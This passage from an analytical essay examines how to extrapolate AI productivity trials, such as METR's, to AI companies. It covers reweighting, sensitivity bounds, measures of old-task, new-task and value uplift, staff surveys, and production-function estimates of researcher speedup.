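Suppose now that 40% of the company's work consists of designing experiments and interpreting results, and that the trial contained nothing like it. The other 60% is programming, with the same 30:70 split as before and so a time ratio of 0.85. The forecaster is willing to assume only that AI's time ratio on the missing work lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1.2. The ratio for the whole company then lies between

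0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.55

and

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.99

so AI might save 45% of the staff's time or almost none of it.

These limits are bounds, not a confidence interval, so narrowing them requires evidence about the missing work rather than a bigger trial of the same kind. AI still saves time overall at both ends of the range. It would have to make the missing work take about 23% longer before the overall speedup disappeared.

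In Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, the error from missing groups likewise depends on two quantities, the share of the target that is missing and how much leaving it out changes the effect. In the simplest case,

error = share missing × (effect in the groups present − effect in the missing groups)

Huang applies the method to a program in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to poor young adults. Among the trial's participants, a grant led to 337 more hours of vocational training. Reweighting the participants to match the rest of the region by age, education and other measured features lowered the estimate to 207 hours and raised its standard error from 16 to 68. The estimated gain in earnings fell by about half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But everyone in the trial had been able and willing to complete a grant application, and many people in the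 region would not have been. Reweighting can't correct for this, even if initiative could be measured perfectly, because the trial included nobody who lacked it.

Huang counts people who drop out of a trial as missing in the same sense. METR's second trial was missing both the developers who refused to work without AI and the tasks that developers withheld. Collecting more information about the remaining developers would not make up for either.

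Features that are the same for everyone at a site cause a related problem, because each site provides only one observation of them. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) tries to predict the effect of microcredit in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Its model has nine terms for differences in interest rates, loan sizes and other local conditions, but six sites allow only five independent comparisons. At least four combinations of these terms therefore remain undetermined, however many households each trial includes.

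Their two-site example is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose AI saves 10% of people's time in a trial where they have little practice with agents and the code is old, and 34% in a trial where they have plenty of practice and the code is new. Together, more practice and newer code add 24 percentage points, but the data can't show how much each adds. The saving at a company with practiced staff and old code could therefore be almost anything. If the forecaster assumes that neither difference changes the saving by more than 20 points in either direction, practice must add between 4 and 20 points, so the company's saving is between 14% and 30%.

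METR's first two trials differed in their tools, developers, projects and pay, so comparing their results can't separate the effects of these four differences.

### Weighting and outcome models

With one modifier, the analyst can calculate the effect in each group separately. But ten yes-or-no modifiers define 1,024 groups, and most would be empty in any realistic trial. Statisticians therefore use models that summarize the modifiers.

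One method weights the participants. In *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results*, Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010) pool the trial with the target population and estimate each member's probability p of being in the trial, given their features. Each trial participant then gets a weight, commonly (1 − p)/p, which is large for those who resemble the target more than the trial because their p is low. In the programming example, familiar tasks get a weight proportional to 0.3/0.8 and unfamiliar ones 0.7/0.2, so each unfamiliar task counts about nine times as much as a familiar one.

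Weights this unequal make the estimate less precise. If every task is equally noisy, 100 tasks weighted this way are only as informative as 39 tasks with equal weights. Even if all the assumptions held, a trial as precise as METR's first would give the 0.85 an interval from about 0.66 to 1.09, so it could not rule out a slowdown even though the recalculated estimate is a speedup.

Another method models the outcome. The analyst fits a model to the trial data that predicts task times with and without AI from the features of each task and person, then averages its predictions over the target's tasks and people. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches. With enough data, they give the right answer if either the model of participation or the model of the outcome is correct. All of these methods still require the three assumptions.

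Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which people who benefited more were much more likely to join the trial. The average effect in the whole simulated population of 2,000 was 1. The table shows each method's typical error (the root mean square), calculated from the bias and variance they report.

| Method | Typical error, about 200 people in the trial | Typical error, about 1,000 in the trial |
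|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighting | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Outcome model | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | 0.39 | 0.17 |

With 200 people in the trial, weighting removed nearly all of the bias but added so much noise that its typical error was larger than with no adjustment. The outcome model did best, partly because the simulation gave it the correct form of the relationship, which a real analyst never knows for certain.

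Stuart and colleagues suggest two checks before trusting such an adjustment. The first is to compare the average estimated probability of participation for those inside and outside the trial. Research on observational studies suggests that if the averages differ by more than 0.25 standard deviations, the adjustment relies heavily on extrapolation. The second is to reweight the trial's control group to resemble the target population, then compare its outcomes with those of people in that population who don't receive the treatment. In their example, a trial of a behavior program in 37 Maryland schools, the control group is compared with the state's other schools. An AI company can't run the second check if everyone there uses AI.

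### What sixteen developers can support

The smallest simulated trials had about 200 participants, while METR's first trial had 16 developers. But the METR trial also had 246 tasks, and that number matters for features that vary among a single developer's tasks. If 80% of the tasks had involved familiar code, the trial would probably have detected a contrast as large as the invented one between 1.2 and 0.7, but it would probably have missed a contrast half as large. An analyst could reasonably reweight the result by one or two task features.

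A trial with 16 developers provides only 16 observations of developer features. Four yes-or-no features define 16 types of developer. If every type were equally common, a random sample of 16 people would miss about six of them. A type that makes up 5% of the population would be absent from 44% of such samples. The warning sign of 0.25 standard deviations is also of little use here, because a random sample of 16 would differ from its population by at least that much on any single feature about a third of the time.

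So the trial can support an average for people like its participants, a rough adjustment for the mix of tasks, and estimates of how much the result would change if practice with agents changed the time ratio by a given amount. It can't support an adjustment for several features of developers at once.

### Modifiers that nobody measured

Statements of that form are sensitivity analyses. They show how strong an unmeasured modifier would have to be to change the conclusion, though they can't show its actual effect.

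In the simplest version, the error is the modifier's influence on the effect multiplied by the difference in how common the modifier is between the trial and the target. For example, 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before. Suppose the same was true in the invented trial, everyone at the company has such experience, and experience lowers the time ratio by 0.2 on every kind of code. The company's ratio would then be 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.56, or about 0.74. For the speedup to disappear, experience would have to raise the ratio by 0.27, which is hard to believe. Uncertainty about experience therefore affects the size of the estimate much more than its direction. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) covers both modifiers measured only in the trial and modifiers measured nowhere. The first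 kind is easier to handle, because the analyst can estimate the modifier's influence from the trial and has to guess only how common it is in the target.

It's often hard to say how much influence an unmeasured modifier could plausibly have. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, suggests using the measured modifiers as a benchmark. The analyst leaves one out and sees how far the estimate moves. In the programming example, leaving out familiarity moves the ratio from 0.85 back to 1.10, a change of 0.25. A change of 0.15 would eliminate the speedup, so an unmeasured modifier 60% as influential as familiarity could be enough. The speedup is fairly secure if familiarity is the strongest modifier anyone can think of, but not if several others seem equally strong.

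Other methods don't require a description of the modifier. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) limits how much the distribution of outcomes can change between the trial and the target, and calculates how large the change would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* (Andridge, Song and West, 2025) requires only summary data on the target population. That could be useful for AI companies, which might be willing to publish averages for their staff but not individual records.

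### A future model is a new treatment

The transport formula changes the shares of the groups but keeps the effect within each group fixed, so it can't account for a new model that changes those effects. If AI agents become able to debug unfamiliar code alone, the 0.7 in the example is out of date, and reweighting the old tasks can't produce the new number. A future model is the hardest case because nobody in any target population has used it yet, so the forecaster can't collect even a small sample.

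Using old trials requires assuming a link between a model's capability and its effect. Experiments can help estimate that link. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models and found that each year of model progress reduced task time by 8%. Capability then becomes another modifier, with data at 13 levels, but the data don't cover models stronger than all 13.

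The link also varies between people and tasks. Merali found much smaller gains in work where the AI had to use tools than in analysis. An earlier paper, Merali (2024), found gains four times as large for less skilled translators as for more skilled ones. At Merali's rate of 8% a year, it would take about seven years to reach a reduction as large as the one METR's pilot found between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which came out far less than seven years apart. A forecaster who applied that rate to AI engineering would have greatly underestimated the reduction, at least on that task.

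### Assuming what is in dispute

An obvious objection is that, to draw the diagram, a forecaster has to know what changes the effect of AI and where a company differs from the trial, and people disagree about both. The calculation is easy once these are known. If the forecaster doesn't know them, the formula still gives a precise answer, but it may not apply to the company. Two forecasters who draw different diagrams can get opposite results from the same trial.

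Pearl and Bareinboim concede much of this. They write that the method demands more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does, and that the analyst must know, at least qualitatively, where the populations may differ. They reply that anyone who applies a result elsewhere relies on such knowledge, whether or not they write it down. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats seems prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism.

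The reply is a good defense of drawing a diagram, but it doesn't show that any particular diagram is correct. As with Steel's solution to the extrapolator's circle, the forecaster has to know where the settings differ, but not how large AI's effect is in the target. Someone who applies METR's 18% unchanged to an AI company is also assuming a diagram, one with no squares on any variable that matters, and few people would defend that diagram if they saw it drawn.

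A diagram also makes disagreements easier to settle. If two forecasters agree on the time ratios for familiar and unfamiliar code but disagree about how much of each a company has, they need a survey of how its staff spend their time. If they agree on the shares but disagree about whether AI helps with designing experiments, they need a trial of that work instead.

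## From time saved to value produced

A forecaster who had the right time ratio for every kind of task at an AI company still wouldn't know how much more its staff produce with AI. People change what they work on when AI speeds up part of their work, so a time ratio can refer to the tasks they used to do or to the tasks they do now. Neither ratio measures how much more valuable their work has become.

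### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, model a person who has a fixed number of hours and divides them among tasks so as to produce the most value. Each task takes t⁰ hours without AI and t¹ hours with it. The old tasks, x⁰, are the ones the person chooses when there is no AI. The new tasks, x¹, are the ones the person chooses when AI is available, including any that they still do by hand. This gives three measures of uplift:

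old-task uplift = Σ t⁰x⁰ ÷ Σ t¹x⁰

new-task uplift = Σ t⁰x¹ ÷ Σ t¹x¹

value uplift = value of x¹ ÷ value of x⁰

Old-task uplift is how many times faster a person with AI would finish the work they did in a day before AI. New-task uplift is how many times longer the work they do in a day with AI would take without it. Forecasters want value uplift, which Cunningham and Whitfill show lies between the other two under certain assumptions.

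If old-task uplift is 1.5, the person can finish the old tasks in two thirds of the day and spend the rest on more of the same, producing 1.5 times as much of everything. They would choose a different mix only if it were worth more, so the lower limit on the rise in value is 1.5-fold. For the upper limit, suppose new-task uplift is 3. Without AI, the person could have done a third of each new task in a day, for a third of the value. They chose the old tasks instead, so those must have been worth at least that much. The new day's work is therefore worth at most three times the old.

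Both arguments assume that the person knows how long each task takes and chooses the best mix. They also assume that doing 1.5 times as much of everything is worth exactly 1.5 times as much, a property called homogeneity of degree one. Without this property, value uplift has no single definition, because its size depends on whether one starts from the old level of value or the new one.

Economists know this result from measuring prices, where money plays the role that hours play in the model of uplift. When some prices fall, a statistician can calculate how much less last year's basket of goods costs now (a Laspeyres index) or how much more this year's basket would have cost last year (a Paasche index). Last year's basket understates the benefit to shoppers, because they can switch to whatever has become cheaper, and this year's basket overstates it. Alexander Konüs showed in 1924 that the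 true change in the cost of living lies between the two.

### Documents and pull requests

METR illustrates the model with a software engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests. At first, each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so the day now yields four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a speedup of 1.33 (8 ÷ 6). The new day's work would take twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5 (12 ÷ 8).

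Value uplift is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. METR supposes that value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, or √(documents × pull requests). Increasing pull requests from 4 to 8 while documents stay at 4 then multiplies value by √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4), or about 1.41, which is a 41% uplift.

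In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The engineer still completes four documents a day, but goes from 0.8 pull requests a day to four.

| Measure | Coding twice as fast | Coding five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task uplift | 33% | 67% |
| Value uplift | 41% | 124% |
| New-task uplift | 50% | 200% |

The limits move further apart as the speedup on part of the work grows. A forecaster could use any of the three measures without being far wrong when effects are small, but with current agents the choice of measure can matter more than the quality of the data.

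For an engineer like this one, who always splits the day equally, the three uplifts are three ways of averaging the same speed factors. If AI made coding ten times as fast, old-task uplift would be 1.8, value uplift 3.2 and new-task uplift 5.5. The same numbers came from averaging the times, the logarithms and the speed factors of two one-hour tasks in the first section. The average of logarithms equals value uplift if each activity is weighted by its share of time before AI and if the elasticity of substitution between activities is one, meaning that people keep dividing their time in the same proportions however fast one activity becomes.

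### Cadillac tasks

Now suppose that documents and pull requests can fully replace each other, and a pull request is worth twice as much as a document. Without AI, a pull request takes five hours and a document takes one, so the engineer writes eight documents a day and no pull requests. When AI cuts the time for a pull request to an hour, the engineer switches to eight pull requests a day, which doubles the value of the day's work. Old-task uplift is 1, because AI doesn't help with documents. New-task uplift is 5, because the eight pull requests would have taken 40 hours by hand instead of eight. If a pull request were worth only 1.1 documents, the engineer would make the same switch and new-task uplift would still be 5, but value would rise by only 10%.

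METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI has made it easy. The time it would have taken without AI greatly overstates its value. For example, one of the two researchers behind the model began building personal apps once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Earlier tools had reduced the effort, but not enough to make building apps worthwhile.

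The apps can't be worth more to people than the time they earlier declined to spend on them. Suppose an app would take 200 hours by hand, ten hours with the earlier tools and half an hour now. Someone who wouldn't spend ten hours on it values it at less than ten hours, so they gain less than 9.5 hours by building it now, not the 199.5 hours saved compared with building it by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity statistics show modest growth.

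Some tasks that people take up because of AI are more than luxuries. A researcher who can't write efficient code for AI chips might use an agent to run an important experiment that would otherwise have had to wait for a colleague. The time the experiment would have taken by hand is also a bad guide to its value. If the researcher could never have done it alone, new-task uplift is infinite and the upper limit is useless.

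The same problem arises in estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the chatbot Claude raises productivity by about 17%. People regularly used Claude for 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast, so Tamkin and McCrory multiplied 0.11 by ln 5. The 11% is based on the work people did before AI, which should make the estimate conservative. But METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because the 80% is based on the particular requests people sent to Claude. Translating a paragraph may be five times as fast with Claude, but that speedup needn't apply to all the translating people did before. Within each broad type of work, people may have moved towards the tasks where AI saves the most time.

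### When the order reverses

The order of the three measures can fail if people are wrong about where AI helps. In the example of the engineer who does four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour, old-task uplift is 33% if AI halves the time for documents but does nothing for pull requests. If the engineer believes instead that AI helps only with pull requests, and moves to one hour of documents and seven hours of pull requests, the new day's work would take nine hours without AI, so new-task uplift is only about 13%. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, which suggests that such mistakes are a practical concern.

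METR lists other reasons why people's choices may not maximize present value. People may spend time on AI now to get better at using it later, or to find out what it can do. Employers also find it hard to reward exactly what they value, so staff may spend their hours on something else. There is also no standard way to divide work into tasks, so two analysts who divide the same day differently can get different uplifts.

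### The tasks in a trial

Developers in METR's 2025 trials listed their tasks before coin flips decided which ones they could use AI for, but they knew it would be about half. METR therefore thinks the lists plausibly fell somewhere between old and new tasks. In the first trial, developers didn't seem to choose different tasks because of AI, so the time saved was closer to a measure of value. By the second, some had started choosing tasks that suit AI, while others kept the tasks that suited it best out of the trial.

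In the fivefold example, an engineer who expects to have AI half of the time might plan as if a pull request took three hours, the average of five and one. The day's list would then have four documents and one and a third pull requests, and a trial with that list would find an uplift of 100%, below the 124% gain in value. If the engineer planned on two hours per pull request, the list would have four documents and two pull requests, and the trial would find 133%. So a trial of this kind gives neither a lower nor an upper limit on value uplift, even if it has no other flaws.

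When researchers give everyone the same task, as METR did in its November pilot, participants can't fill the trial with Cadillac tasks. The value of the result then depends on whether, and how often, a company would have wanted that task done.

### Transcripts from seven people

METR studied 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff produced in January 2026. It used one language model to summarize each session and a second, GPT-5, to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts of the work without AI. METR instructed GPT-5 to leave out failed attempts, abandoned work, and time spent setting up the agents. It then divided this estimate by the time the person had actually spent to get the factors of about 1.5 to 13.

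METR measured the time a person actually spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they had typed at least one message, and it counted each window only once if several agents were running. Someone who read an agent's code for half an hour without typing would add no time to the total, which makes the factor too high. The factor would be too low if someone typed one line and then took a break, because that would still add ten minutes.

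In the model's terms, the result is new-task uplift for only some of the new tasks, because the transcripts leave out everything people did without Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so uplift for the whole day is 2.5. Value uplift is probably lower still. One staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated hours, without AI. Treating that work as worthless would reduce a factor of 4 to 2.1. The work was presumably worth something, so the right figure for that person would be between 2.1 and 4.

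The time estimates also seem to be too long. METR compared 34 of them with estimates by its staff. The two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, but the original estimates were more often higher than lower. One reason is that the staff specialize in their work and would be faster than a generic experienced engineer. When several staff members estimated their own daily speedup, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts. METR calls its factors a "soft" upper bound on the productivity gain because the true gain could still be higher, for example if AI outside Claude Code provided a much larger benefit. It considers this unlikely for these seven people.

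The person with the largest factor had, on average, at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.5. In METR's first two trials, developers worked on one task at a time, so the results may leave out a benefit of running agents in parallel. But the tasks someone gives to a third or fourth agent may well be the least valuable ones.

### Days with more than 24 hours of work

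Outsiders can't get a company's transcripts, but they can sometimes see its code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adapted METR's method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

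The 2% is an unreliable starting point because it represents two days out of 101. In the next two quarters, which had four to six times as many days of data, the share was about 1%. The rise since then is much too large to be chance if the days are independent. The share of days with at least 12 hours of estimated work also rose, from 7% in late 2025 to 25%.

These figures don't give a speed factor, because Epoch didn't know how long anyone had worked. If the contributors worked eight hours a day, a day with 24 estimated hours would mean a new-task uplift of 3. But Epoch assigned work to the days on which people saved changes to the code, so if someone worked for three days and saved everything on the last, Epoch would count it all as one day's work.

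The three models ranked the pull requests by size similarly but gave different estimates of the hours they represented. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The change between years is therefore more reliable than the number of hours in either year, since a model that doubles every estimate would do so in both. Epoch describes the estimates as an upper bound on time saved for the same reason as METR: without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

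Counts of code measure value even less directly. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa uses this figure to estimate researcher uplift, but a count of lines doesn't account for how difficult or useful the code was.

### What 349 workers believed

Surveys let researchers ask about value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. One question was about speed and three were about value. For the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

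The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2, and the median for speed was 3. The model predicts a lower figure for value than for speed if respondents answered the speed question about their new tasks, and the medians are not far from the fivefold example's factors of 2.24 for value and 3 for speed. METR had expected a bigger difference. For example, an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed uplift of at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website has little value.

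The sample is a weak point. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though a much larger share of its staff and their contacts did. Those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, which may have drawn in some people without strong opinions.

METR also checked whether people's answers were consistent. About two thirds of the original 359 respondents had at least one anomaly, and METR removed ten who showed a pattern of them. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, but the fraction of value produced without AI should be roughly the reciprocal of the answer in months, and the two differed noticeably. Consistency is also limited evidence of accuracy, since someone who firmly believes that AI has doubled their output will give matching answers whether or not it has.

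Another check was how much people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep them for that month. Most of the extra value from AI goes to the employer, so a figure this low doesn't rule out that respondents' work has doubled in value. METR gives this result little weight because some people would have given up more than their whole salary, and because the salaries were guesses by Claude Opus 4.6.

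METR looked closely at the seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value.

METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the gap between believed and measured effects in the first trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. Another possibility is that their work is less suited to AI. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If that explanation is right, people who know about the error can partly correct for it, and the other groups' answers are too high.

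### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Employees of AI companies are the most relevant people to ask. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive on average. They recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. About half of the respondents answered an open invitation, and the rest were among 207 people Anthropic contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. That response rate is much higher than METR's, but the answers weren't anonymous, and the employees were rating their employer's product.

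Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* reported how much more they got done in the same time by choosing a band, such as "20-40%". The top band covered everything above 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it, so the average depends on the value assigned to that band. Using 300% instead of 110% would raise the average by about 27 percentage points.

The question was about how much people got done, not what it was worth. Respondents also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened otherwise, which comes to about 16% of all their work. If this extra work was worth nothing, the 50% gain in quantity would be a 26% gain in value. If it was worth as much as the rest, value would also rise by 50%. Staff said the extra work included useful but tedious testing and documentation as well as optional extras such as interactive dashboards, so the gain in value is probably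 between 26% and 50%, provided that the 50% estimate is right.

Anthropic acknowledged METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains, but replied that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown, such as large and complex codebases, resemble the tasks its own staff choose not to give to Claude. That is a reason to expect a larger true gain at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the staff can judge the size of the gain. METR's developers were also free not to use AI when they thought it wouldn't help.

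Later figures came with less explanation. The fourfold gain in productivity that Redwood Research doubted came from the system card Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model. Redwood complained that the public couldn't tell what staff had been asked. If staff meant that their current work would take four times as long without AI, they were reporting new-task uplift. For someone who splits the day equally between coding and other work, as in METR's examples, new-task uplift of 4 would mean that coding was seven times as fast and that value had risen about 2.6-fold. Redwood tentatively guessed that AI was worth as much as having all staff work 1.55 times as fast.

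Anthropic has also used staff surveys to judge risk. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on 16 employees' views of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes this survey in detail. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%.

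Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only on the worrying answers could only lower the total. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The heading above the key question also described capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

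METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. It recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 researchers in a later survey thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

The errors in these surveys can go in either direction. Employees who rate their company's product by name have some reason to exaggerate its benefits, but they have some reason to give lower answers when a high one could mean that the model is dangerous and leads a colleague to message them. A forecaster who combines the two kinds of survey therefore can't assume that Anthropic's staff are always too optimistic about AI.

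### Correcting for the known gap

According to METR, its first trial is the only study to have collected survey answers and field-experiment results on the same measure from the same people. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, which can also be expressed as a difference of 0.4 between speed factors or about 40 percentage points of task time. All three descriptions fit the trial, but applying them to larger speedup estimates from other surveys gives different results, so the trial alone doesn't determine which correction to use.

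| Reported factor | Divided by 1.5 | Reduced by 0.4 | With 40 points added to the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Depending on the correction method, the median speedup of 3x reported in METR's survey falls to between 1.4x and 2.6x. Correcting the survey's value answers of 1.4x to 2x requires a further assumption, because the trial measured errors about time and nobody has measured errors about value. The corrected range would run from a slight loss to a 60% gain. For other groups, even the direction of the error is uncertain, since the freelancers who wrote a toy web server in 2022 underestimated their gain.

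METR's respondents may have made the same error as the developers in the first trial. Their median estimate for March 2025 was a factor of 1.3, close to what those developers believed at about that time. But the respondents were different people doing different work, so AI may really have been helping them.

Self-reports may be better evidence of how much value uplift has grown than of how large it is. The median respondent estimated value uplift at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If people overestimate by the same factor for both dates, the error cancels, and value uplift grew about 1.5-fold. But respondents gave both answers in the same sitting, and someone impressed by the latest agents may remember the older tools as worse than they were. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would avoid relying on memory. It also recommends asking managers and productivity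 researchers, who might judge a team's gain more impartially than its members do.

More measurements of the gap would help most, and some would take almost no extra work. In an experiment like METR's November pilot, researchers could ask the people using Fable 5 how long the same result would have taken them with Opus 4.6, and compare the answers with the measured factor of 1.8. Repeating this with each new model would show whether people's errors are stable enough to correct for.

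## From a faster researcher to faster research

In surveys, people estimate how much more their whole output is worth with AI. A forecaster can also calculate that gain from the speedup on one part of the job, such as coding. The forecaster can then calculate how much a laboratory gains when all its researchers improve by that much. Both calculations depend on how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

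### When half the work stays the same

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed factor = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the time it used to, so the researcher is about 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

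Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, so it gives old-task uplift. Researchers who can code faster may gain more by changing the mix, for example by testing ideas in code that they used to think through on paper. To allow for this, economists use a production function, which is a formula for total output given the quantity of each input. A common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

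output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. METR's square-root formula for documents and pull requests is a Cobb-Douglas function with β = 0.5. Under this function, researchers who use their time well spend the same share of it on coding however fast coding becomes, and their uplift is s^β. If coding is eight times as fast (s = 8), uplift is √8, or about 2.83. Uplift has no ceiling, because extra code always makes up for some of the shortage of other work.

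Cobb-Douglas is one case of a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far people change the mix. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, researchers raise the ratio of code to other work by about σ percent. Inputs with a low σ are complements, like cars and tires, and inputs with a high σ are substitutes, like tea and coffee. For researchers who use their time as well as possible,

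uplift = [β × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to zero gives Amdahl's law, and the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches one. The table shows the uplift for someone who spent half their time coding before AI.

| Speed factor on coding | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
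| 8 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 2.83 | 4.50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 10 | 50.5 |

The top row uses the speed factor from METR's late-2025 trial, a gain so small that the elasticity has almost no effect on uplift. Once coding is a hundred times as fast, uplift could be anywhere from 2 to 50, depending on the elasticity.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa estimates researcher uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code per person that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026. The eight is a quantity of code, not a speed, so it also depends on how much time people now spend coding:

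code output factor = speed factor on coding × (time spent coding now ÷ time spent coding before)

For each elasticity, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming that coding used to take half their time and that AI doesn't help with anything else.

| Elasticity (σ) | Implied speed factor on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
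|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other work. Producing eight times the code then takes an enormous coding speedup, which frees most of the time coding used to take. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time on coding, so a modest speedup produces eight times the code. Uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases.

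This agreement is partly a coincidence. For a code output factor M and an elasticity near one, changing σ changes the logarithm of uplift by approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The bracket is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If code output had risen only 2.5-fold, the bracket would be about −0.5 instead of 0.08, and the elasticity would matter more.

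The figure also sets a lower limit on the elasticity. If code and other work were perfect complements, researchers could at most double both, so they would never produce eight times the code. Kwa doubts that coding has become more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it, and infers that σ is at least 0.5. This inference assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Someone confident that code and judgment are strong complements could instead conclude from the same data that Anthropic's staff write too much code.

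Uplift depends much more on β, the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa set β at 0.5 because that was roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.87 with β at 0.3 and 4.29 with β at 0.7. It falls below two if coding took less than a third of researchers' time. Anthropic could probably settle the value of β with old calendars and a short survey, so this is one of the easiest uncertainties in the chain to reduce.

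### What the extra code is worth

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It adds that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so it could change as people start or stop contributing.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing eight by Kwa's central estimate, 1.83, leaves 4.4 times as much real code, which implies an uplift of about 2.1.

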